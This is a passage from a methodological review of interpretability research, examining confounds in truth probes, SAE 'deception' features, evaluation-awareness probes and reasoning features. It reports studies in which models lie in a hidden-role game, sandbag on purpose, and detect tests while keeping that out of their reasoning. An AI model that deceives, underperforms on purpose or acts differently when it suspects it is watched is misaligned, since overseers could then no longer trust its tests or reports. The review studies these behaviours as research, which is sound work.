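If TruthfulQA's correct answers contain more negations than its incorrect ones, a direction computed as the difference between their mean activations will partly encode negation. Testing the direction on new TruthfulQA questions does little to reveal this, because their answers share the pattern. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, takes 81 TruthfulQA questions, extracts a direction from some and evaluates it on the rest. This split rules out gains from particular answers used in extraction, but not gains from a style that runs through the whole benchmark.

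A direction that made a model deny and hedge more could therefore raise the score even with a perfect judge, because "no" is the right answer to whether coughing stops a heart attack, whatever made the model say it. A component that made the model less willing to accept a question's false premise would also raise the score, but few people would call that truthfulness without qualification.

The audit doesn't show that any of this happened, because Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers, not steered models. They also point out that negation is often the right response to a misconception, so a truthful model should use it a lot. Li and colleagues' best probe reached 83.3%, well above what the six surface features achieved, although the two figures come from different sets of answers. The gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are also hard to explain by negation alone if most of the answers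 there are things like names and dates. Still, a probe trained on TruthfulQA needs to beat something closer to 69% than 50% before its accuracy is much evidence that it detects truth, and a steering result needs a test in which denying things doesn't raise the score.

### Features labeled "deception"

If deception features affected honesty in general, their effect should also appear on tests that have little in common with TruthfulQA, which would avoid some of these problems. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, argued for something like this, though their main subject was why models sometimes claim to have experiences. They found that prompting a model to keep focusing on its own focus reliably produced such claims, and they wanted to know whether the claims were role-play.

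In Llama 3.3 70B they selected SAE features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty", along with several about role-play. In each trial they picked two to four of these at random and lowered or raised them together. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. Its answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features lowered and in 16% with them raised.

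Berg and colleagues then steered the same features on TruthfulQA. A judge model rated 44% of answers truthful with the features lowered and 20% with them raised, and the lowered condition did better in 28 of the 29 question categories they could compare. They inferred that the features might lie on a "domain-general honesty axis". If so, the model is more honest with the features lowered. It also claims experience in that condition, so its usual denials, rather than those claims, may be the role-play.

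The controls included three other prompts: one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no preparation. The model never claimed experience in response to any of them, whether the features were low or high, so lowering the features probably doesn't just make the model say yes. The TruthfulQA results also suggest this, because a model that said yes to everything would do badly on questions whose correct answer is so often a denial.

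The other controls tested whether lowering the features just weakens the model's training against certain kinds of output, including claims of consciousness. Berg and colleagues tried violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, with 20 trials each, and rated the outputs from 1 to 5. With the features lowered, the average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35. A general weakening should have raised them, so this is decent evidence against it. But if the model refuses such prompts very firmly, its training could have weakened somewhat without changing the ratings. Berg and colleagues don't rule out a partial effect like this.

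### Other explanations for the honesty axis

Nobody knows whether Llama is conscious, so the 96% and 16% can't show which answer is honest. Evidence about honesty has to come from TruthfulQA, and that evidence is weak.

Berg and colleagues report no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If it would also have scored 0.44, then lowering the features had no effect on the score and raising them reduced it. That drop would be easy to explain without appealing to honesty, since raising features for deception and role-play might make the model answer in character, for example as a conspiracy theorist or a superstitious person.

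They also report no control with random features, and results from the same model suggest that one is necessary. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to undo deliberate underperformance in Llama 3.3 70B with features from the same provider, Goodfire. A prompt telling the model to do badly cut its accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. Some features with labels related to deception or evaluation restored more of the lost accuracy than unrelated ones did, but so did a feature for Japanese emoticons. The post mentions that steering may only add "more targeted noise".

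Answer style could also have affected the score. With the features lowered, typical replies to the consciousness question were "Yes. I am here. Now." With them raised, the model tended to give longer explanations about being a program that processes information. If lowering the features also shortened the TruthfulQA answers, those answers would have had fewer sentences that could be false. Comparing answer lengths would be an easy way to check this.

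Berg and colleagues also asked the judge to label each response truthful or deceptive, with no option for an honest mistake. If raising the features made the model worse at recalling facts, its wrong answers would count as deceptive even though it had no better information to conceal. And because each trial drew from a mixed pool of features, some may have changed the consciousness claims while others changed the accuracy, in which case no single axis explains both.

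Other work casts some doubt on the conclusion about role-play. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and used classifiers trained on activations to look for beliefs that contradicted the answers. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. If the models had an honesty axis of the kind Berg and colleagues propose, we would expect the classifiers to indicate that the denials were untruthful, though the study did not repeat the steering experiment and such classifiers have their own problems.

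### Lies without active deception features

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception features on lies that were easy to recognize. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the villains. They gave each model a made-up transcript of the game so far, told it that it was the secret leader, and asked it to tell the other players which side it was on. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

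In a Gemma model, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and the only one that reliably became active was about secrecy. DeLeeuw and colleagues then tested more than a hundred deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Even with these at their lowest setting, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster. One of the features had the label "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", which is also on Berg and colleagues' list for the same model. Steering itself worked, since lowering a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

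The study is preliminary, with 2 to 30 games per model. Berg and colleagues' set included role-play features, so it should apply even if lying in a game is closer to fiction than to deception because everyone expects it. An honesty axis that has no effect on a flat lie about one's team is also not very general. A simpler explanation may be that the labels describe which texts activate the features, not what the model is doing when it lies.

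DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. In scenarios about insider trading, the activations of all the features together separated replies in which Llama made the trade from replies in which it refused. But the most useful individual features were about things like quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades. A reply that places an order will contain those whether or not anyone is being dishonest, so this separation can't support a deception label either.

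### Two studies with random controls

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides better evidence for a deception direction. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. Some told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. Because the fact is in the prompt, a false answer can't be due to ignorance, which is an advantage over TruthfulQA.

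Luikham computed a difference of means for fabrication in scenarios where the model was told to lie and another in scenarios where it wasn't, then subtracted each while the model answered the second kind. Among the scenarios where the model had previously fabricated, the direction from instructed lies turned 96.55% of answers honest, and the direction from spontaneous lies turned 86.2%. Six random directions averaged 35%, an effect that a study without random controls could wrongly credit to the direction it found, but both fabrication directions beat that average by more than 50 points. The test used few scenarios (the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29) and only one model, and the judge model agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings. Still, the direction from instructed lies also worked against spontaneous lies, which weren't used to choose it.

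Even so, "the deception direction" would be the wrong name, because at least two quite different directions steer deception. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous versions were almost perpendicular (their cosine for fabrication was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction). Probes for spontaneous deception at that token were also barely better than guessing, at 53%, so Luikham's directions change deception but aren't much use for predicting it. The flips also don't prove that the directions work by changing honesty itself. The true fact is always in the prompt, so a direction that made the model repeat its prompt more faithfully would also turn fabrications into honest answers.

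Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, also used random controls, with a less convincing result. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what one part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing activations. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as non-deceptive if it revealed the word and as deceptive otherwise. By the definition of "deception feature" used here, that scoring is mostly wrong, because a model can withhold the word without deceiving anyone, as a bank clerk does when refusing to read out a customer's PIN.

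They identified 112 "deception features", partly by checking whether steering them flipped the answer, and concentrated on the ten that occurred most often. Steering these down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering them up made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. That last result doesn't fit well with any name that implies a scale from honest to deceptive. The changes were very large (five times a feature's normal activation, in either direction), and perhaps large changes of any kind tend to make the model reveal the word.

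The random controls can't rule that out, because Lim and colleagues drew them from the other features on their own list. The controls show that the ten features mattered more than others that had passed the same selection, but not that the ten mattered more than arbitrary features. The name "secrecy features" would fit the evidence, and "features that affect whether Qwen3-4B keeps a secret word" would fit it better.

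### Separating honesty from answering style

What all of this calls for is a test in which style and truth come apart. One could ask about the same misconception in two ways, for example "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" and "Can people crack their knuckles for years without getting arthritis?" The truthful answers are no and yes. Here is how two components might look on such a test, with invented numbers:

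| | "No" is true | "Yes" is true | Benchmark with 80% "no" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Component that favors denial | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Component that favors the truth | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The two components were indistinguishable on the lopsided benchmark. The same method works for length and hedging if some of the true answers are short and blunt and some of the false ones are long and cautious. Answers that commit to nothing should be counted separately. To test honesty and not just accuracy, the benchmark should also take questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting and add a reason to lie, as in Luikham's scenarios.

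Namjoo and colleagues ran the style-swapping part of this test, but on classifiers. Neither Li and colleagues nor any of the four deception studies ran it on a steered model. Luikham came closest, and used known facts, transfer between settings and random directions, but did not vary the style of the answers independently of their truth. The test would not be hard to run, because both of Namjoo and colleagues' 131-pair sets are public. A researcher could steer a model along a truthful direction, or lower a deception feature, and record whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer in each pair than to the false one. If accuracy goes up on TruthfulQA and down on the swapped pairs, the component mostly affects style. If accuracy goes up on both, and random directions of the same size don't have that effect, the case for a name like "truthful" is much stronger.

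## Checking the examples used to find the component: evaluation awareness and truth

The confounds that distort a test score can also get into the contrast set a researcher uses to find a component. If every true example is long and every false one is short, the labels "true" and "long" apply to the same examples, and adding more examples of the same kind won't show whether the component tracks truth or length.

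A crossed design fixes this by varying the property and its confound independently, like the earlier test with both "no" and "yes" as true answers. Here, that would mean collecting true and false texts, with long and short ones of each. A component that tracks truth has to separate true from false among the long texts and among the short ones.

### Tests and things that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). This matters for safety because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the distinction in the model's activations. On one set of questions, their chosen probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separated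 test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations.

Those baselines are useful, but each covers only one shortcut, and test questions also tend to have a recognizable layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that math questions from real users scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

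Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate where a prompt comes from (its context) from how it is laid out (its format):

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Rewritten requests: user requests that another model turned into benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Dialogue lines: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a reasoning test | User requests: opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

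Researchers often train a probe for evaluation awareness by comparing benchmark questions with user requests, which differ in context, format and length. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova sampled user requests to match the benchmark questions in length, with 1,076 prompts in each group.

Devbunova then trained one probe on those two groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

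| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups (standard) | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

To measure how much format matters to the standard probe, we can average its figures for the two benchmark-format groups and subtract the average for the two free-form groups:

effect of format = (98.8 + 94.5)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 ≈ 97 points

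Doing the same for context gives

effect of context = (98.8 + 0)/2 − (0 + 94.5)/2 ≈ 2 points

So the standard probe detects almost nothing but format, even though it correctly classifies more than 99% of the examples in the two groups it was trained on. For the probe trained on all four groups, format has an effect of about 3 points and context about 96.

Devbunova also had the user requests rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, which suggests that the probe responds to layout rather than formality. Even small details of the layout had large effects. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when some accidentally included a filled-in answer, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed these answers.

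### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova's conclusion that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept seems too optimistic. Each group has its own source, and the test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so a probe could get these results by recognizing the datasets.

A probe can easily recognize four datasets in a space with thousands of dimensions. A straight line can't always separate two of four points on a sheet of paper from the other two, but a flat cut through a triangular pyramid can separate any two corners from the other two. A researcher could check whether the probe is only recognizing datasets by giving them arbitrary labels, for example "red" for benchmark questions and user requests and "blue" for dialogue lines and rewritten requests. If a probe learns these labels as easily as "evaluation" and "deployment", its high accuracy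 is little evidence that the model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use.

The dialogue lines are a particular problem. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and acknowledges that this only approximates the original task. A line like "Excuse me, does this bus go to the airport?" (an invented example) contains no sign that it comes from a test, so the standard probe's 0% is hardly a mistake. The repaired probe's 100% is suspiciously good and probably reflects something about the style of MuTual.

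Length may also have become a shortcut again, since Devbunova matched it only between benchmark questions and user requests. Dialogue lines are shorter than user requests, and benchmark questions are slightly shorter than rewritten requests, so the evaluation prompts are shorter in both formats.

The closest thing to a test on new sources was a check on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to evaluate safety. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. The repaired probe failed completely if "evaluation" means that a prompt comes from a test. But if it means that the model recognizes a test, we can't tell whether the probe failed, because Llama may not recognize these prompts as tests. A better design would fill each of the four cells from several sources and leave some sources out of training.

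### Several abilities with one name

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested how well open models themselves could classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. It did well on benchmark questions but got almost all of the rewritten requests wrong, as a format detector would.

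They also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models. If these all measured one ability, models that did well on one should have done well on the others, which would be convergent evidence. Only 1 of the 15 correlations was significant. Recognizing tests in chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with classifying Devbunova's prompts and at −0.11 with how well a probe could read the distinction from activations. With 32 to 36 models per correlation, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, but measures of the same ability should be more than weakly related.

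Nayan and colleagues also report results that favor a real internal signal. They paraphrased a set of questions about whether the model was in testing or deployment, which cut Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still had an AUC of at least 0.98. The probe therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still be detecting a difference in topic between the two groups, since paraphrasing keeps the topic.

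Steering gave stronger evidence that the signal matters, since it changed the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks and random directions didn't. But steering toward "evaluation" made the model comply with harmful requests more often. When Nayan and colleagues instead told 35 models that a grader would assess their responses, compliance fell by about 5 points on average. It is hard to see why an "evaluation awareness direction" would have the opposite effect from telling a model it is being evaluated.

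All of these studies label prompts by source or framing, which doesn't show whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to get that information for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten probes built on the original model could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared.

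The probes did poorly. The four that came from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. The best of the other six reached 0.661. One contrast-based probe scored 0.931 on a benchmark called BBH, but every BBH prompt in the study began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

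The symbol's meaning is also uncertain. The model used it on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5% of HarmBench requests. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions, but not on those it had flagged as possible evaluations because of the request's apparent intent. The contrast-based probes may therefore have been detecting something else. But telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol to at most 1% of answers, so the symbol isn't just a reaction to question layout.

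One of the contrast-based directions was much better at changing the symbol than at predicting it. Steering along it toward evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering toward deployment lowered it to 0.2%. As a predictor, the direction had a median AUC of 0.485, which is no better than guessing. "Direction that changes how often the model marks a prompt as an evaluation" would be a fair description, but the direction would be a poor monitor.

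### When "true" is also the answer asked for

Researchers often train truth probes in situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth. The true answer is then always the answer the task asks for, so the two labels are identical. Inspecting the examples' wording or length won't reveal this confound, which Jayabahu (2026) calls perfect aliasing and demonstrates with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

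The prompt gives the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

| Who is asking | True bit | Answer the task asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the labels for "true bit" and "answer asked for" are identical, so training a probe on those rows alone produces the same probe whichever name the researcher gives it. In the rival rows the two labels are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer asked for will look like a truth probe with its outputs reversed.

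Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave a false answer to every rival. The probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, which means it ranked the two values the wrong way round almost every time. The answer asked for in those conversations was the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUC for that answer was 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations recovered the true bit with an AUC of 1.000, although someone who knew only the 0.006 figure might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

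The design also varies the bit independently of the symbol the model has to write. Each prompt specifies two letters, one for 0 and one for 1, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter. This Gemma model always gives rivals the requested answer, so the design doesn't separate the requested answer from the one the model gives, and either could explain the 0.006.

A probe trained on aliased examples can still track the truth, but we can't predict whether it will. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally conversations tracked the truth quite well, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Testing on more ally conversations doesn't help distinguish these cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but their AUCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

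Jayabahu points out that training on both kinds of conversation also used more examples, roughly 700 instead of 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. More ally conversations alone probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the labels would still have agreed on all of them. A bigger practical difficulty is that the remedy needs labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an auditor may not have.

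Even the better probe supports only a modest name for the direction it found. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. Simple copying is less likely given a test in which an instructed version of Gemma had to work the bit out by comparing two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. However, steering along the direction that recovered the stated bit so well barely changed whether the reward-trained Gemma told the truth. When Jayabahu tried it, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested.

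In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used statements that varied both in whether they are true today and in whether the character would have accepted them. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin would probably have endorsed it. A probe that tracks what the character should say would give this statement a high score, while one that tracks present-day truth would give it a low score.

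After Llama 3.3 70B was trained on a character's answers, false statements the character would have believed scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Statements that were true in the character's time and remain true scored 0.86. Training had raised the score of the false statements by only 0.05, so the probe mostly didn't follow the role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text. That could help explain the 0.43, since many old books discuss the aether.

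### Negated statements

Truth probes had a similar problem with negation. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues investigated why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. According to Poulis and colleagues, they found that truth occupied two dimensions of the activation space. One direction separated true statements from false ones whether or not they contained a negation. Along the other, the order of true and false was reversed for negated statements.

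"The city of Paris is in France" is true, and the city and country match. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but the city and country don't match. A match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated statement false, so a probe that only detects matches will label every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, compared with 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger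 and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional picture seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

Evidence also suggests that larger, more capable models have less of this problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper counts any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, but the trend gives some support to the idea of a truth direction.

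Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. They take this as confirmation that the truth direction comes from the model and not from the probe. The control does show that the separation depends on the trained model, but a trained model also represents whether Paris and France match, so the control can't distinguish truth from matching.

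Including negated statements in the contrast set deals with negation but can leave other limits. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the truth of those statements could be read, but with a different direction. The researcher could call the original probe a "truth probe for simple facts" so that fewer people would use it on arithmetic.

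### Length in a dataset for steering

Researchers can know about a confound, try to remove it and still fail. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted a steering vector for warmth. They had language models write five replies to each of 1,000 prompts, from very cold to very warm, with the same factual content and the same level of agreement with the user. The control on agreement worked well. A model reviewed the replies to 503 prompts where the reply should contradict the user, and no reply at any level of warmth endorsed the user's false belief.

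The control on length worked less well. Cold replies tend to be curt, and despite limits on length, the warmest reply was longer than the coldest for 79.5% of prompts, by an average of 7.7 words. These are the replies used to compute the steering vector.

How serious this looks depends on how it is measured. A classifier given only the word count picked the correct level out of five 23.6% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. But reply lengths vary a lot from one prompt to another, so it is hard to tell a reply's level from its length without knowing the prompt. A difference of means cancels out that variation, because every prompt contributes one warm and one cold reply, but the 7.7-word difference remains. For paired data, the 79.5% is therefore a better indication of the problem. A classifier given seven surface features, including length, punctuation and pronouns,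 reached 43.1% on the same five-level task.

One solution would be to keep the 205 prompts where the warmest reply wasn't longer and add 205 of the others, chosen so that their length differences are similar in size but opposite in direction. That would leave at most 410 prompts, but length would no longer favor warmth. If the new steering vector worked about as well as the old one, length probably wasn't responsible for much of the effect. A researcher who considers curtness part of coldness might reasonably object that this removes some of the coldness too. In that case, the definition of coldness should include curtness, and a vector that only makes replies longer still shouldn't be described as making them warmer.

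### Auditing a contrast set

Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that a dataset for steering should have to pass an audit based on the answers alone before anyone uses it, like the one that exposed surface cues in TruthfulQA. The cases above suggest a somewhat broader procedure:

1. List what differs between the groups besides the property in the name. Include source, layout, length, first word, topic, negation and what the task asks the model to do.
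2. Try to predict the label from each of these without using the model's activations. If the texts come in pairs, make the comparison within pairs.
3. For each difference that predicts the label, collect examples of the missing combinations, such as ordinary requests in benchmark format or short warm replies. Check that length and source haven't become new shortcuts among the added examples.
4. Report the result for every combination separately. The standard probe for evaluation awareness was right about 99% of the time on the two groups it trained on and 51% of the time on average across all four.
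5. Test on sources and templates that played no part in training, and compare the result with a probe trained on arbitrary labels for the same groups.
6. Recompute the component from the balanced examples and see whether it still predicts or changes the behavior.

Researchers may be unable to collect some combinations, for example because nobody has caught the model deceiving anyone. They can still use the component, but its name should then cover both possibilities, as in "direction for the true or requested answer".

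## Testing what activates the component: reasoning features

Suppose a feature is active whenever a model writes "wait" and goes back over its work. One researcher calls it a backtracking feature, and another thinks it only detects the word "wait". Both names fit every example so far, so the researchers need texts that fit only one of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two in *Beyond Token Scale*. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking, and "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using the word. If the feature is active on the first text and inactive on the second, "backtracking" is probably the wrong name.

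### From ten words to 46 features

Before they answer, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate a long chain of thought full of words like "wait" and "maybe". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues suspected that such words mark moments of reasoning inside the model (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, 2026). They compared R1's chains of thought with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used much more often.

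Galichin and colleagues then scored 65,536 SAE features in a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. A feature scored well if it was unusually active around most of the ten words, rather than just one or two, in the window from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. They went through the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

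A search that starts from words can still find features that do more than detect words. A feature that is active around "wait" might represent the second thoughts that the word introduces, and Galichin and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for a similar interpretation.

One experiment tested steering with ten features on three benchmarks. Nine of the features had been chosen because they raised accuracy on one of the three. Six features raised accuracy on all three. The largest gain came from feature 61104, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 problems to 20. That is a small gain for the best of ten features, and the comparison was with no steering rather than with steering random features. Five of the six also lengthened the chain of thought, which can raise accuracy by itself, but feature 61104 shortened it slightly.

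The other evidence is about when the features appear. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no reasoning training, then adapted the SAE in stages to the reasoning model and to R1's chains of thought. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original model on ordinary text, and only 4% had one when that model was processing chains of thought. The share rose to between 51% and 60% when the reasoning model was processing chains of thought.

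This is probably the stronger evidence. A model without reasoning training can still recognize the word "wait", so plain word detectors should have appeared at the 4% stage. But reasoning training also teaches a model when to write "wait", so a feature that just makes "wait" the likely next word would appear at the same stage as a feature for second thoughts.

Other researchers have chosen similar names. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared models under chain-of-thought (CoT) and plain prompts, then swapped "CoT-reasoning features" into the plain runs. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) searches for features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the top-ranked features could move a model off a wrong path, and it raised accuracy by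 7 points. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses the boldest wording. It calls SAE directions "reasoning vectors" and assumes that each basic reasoning behavior has one.

### Three criteria and a hundred candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to refute names of this kind. They count something as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

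- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays about as active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The reasoning came either from s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems with chains of thought, or from a broader set of everyday and scientific questions. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups in units of their spread:

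d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). If a feature averages 30 on reasoning texts and 20 on the others, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, then d = 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features in each configuration, meaning each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the 14 main configurations. In one setting where they also reported AUC, candidates with an average d of 0.83 had an average AUC of only 0.667. The typical candidate there was more active on the reasoning text in about two out of three random pairs, so it was a mediocre detector of reasoning even before adversarial testing.

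The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. Across the six combinations of Gemma-3 model and layer, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

Style can account for most of what such a comparison finds. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. They found 50 features that were more active on the output of reasoning models than on that of ordinary mathematical models, and judged that 40 of them responded to things like whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters. Both groups of texts contained mathematical reasoning, so it isn't surprising that most of the difference was style. The groups of texts that Ma and colleagues compared differ in reasoning,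 but also in topic, tone and source.

### Inserting a few tokens

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into passages from the Pile and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a three-token phrase. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage, and inserting them doesn't turn a news report into reasoning.

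Each feature's class depends on the method that raised its activation most, again measured by d:

| Largest d | Class | Share of candidates in the main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

The effects also had to be statistically significant. Taking the best of eight methods favors large values, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce even a d of 0.2.

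The first three rows for each configuration add up to the paper's main result, that 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to a few inserted tokens. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but it comes from the 14 main ones. Including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features, widens the range to 43% to 96%. The two Gemma-2 models were much less sensitive, with 1% to 8% of candidates in the top class.

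The headline figure includes features that responded only weakly, and a response to a cue word doesn't rule out a broader meaning. "Wait" is evidence that someone is reconsidering, so a good backtracking feature might become a little more active when it appears. The size of the increase therefore matters, relative to the feature's usual activation on reasoning. Ma and colleagues report this comparison for one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on mathematics. Mean activation across features rose from 417 to 550, almost the 558 seen on real reasoning, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning. A few very active features probably dominate the means. For a more typical feature, the inserted tokens seem to account for only about a third of the difference between its starting activation and its level on reasoning.

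### Writing counterexamples

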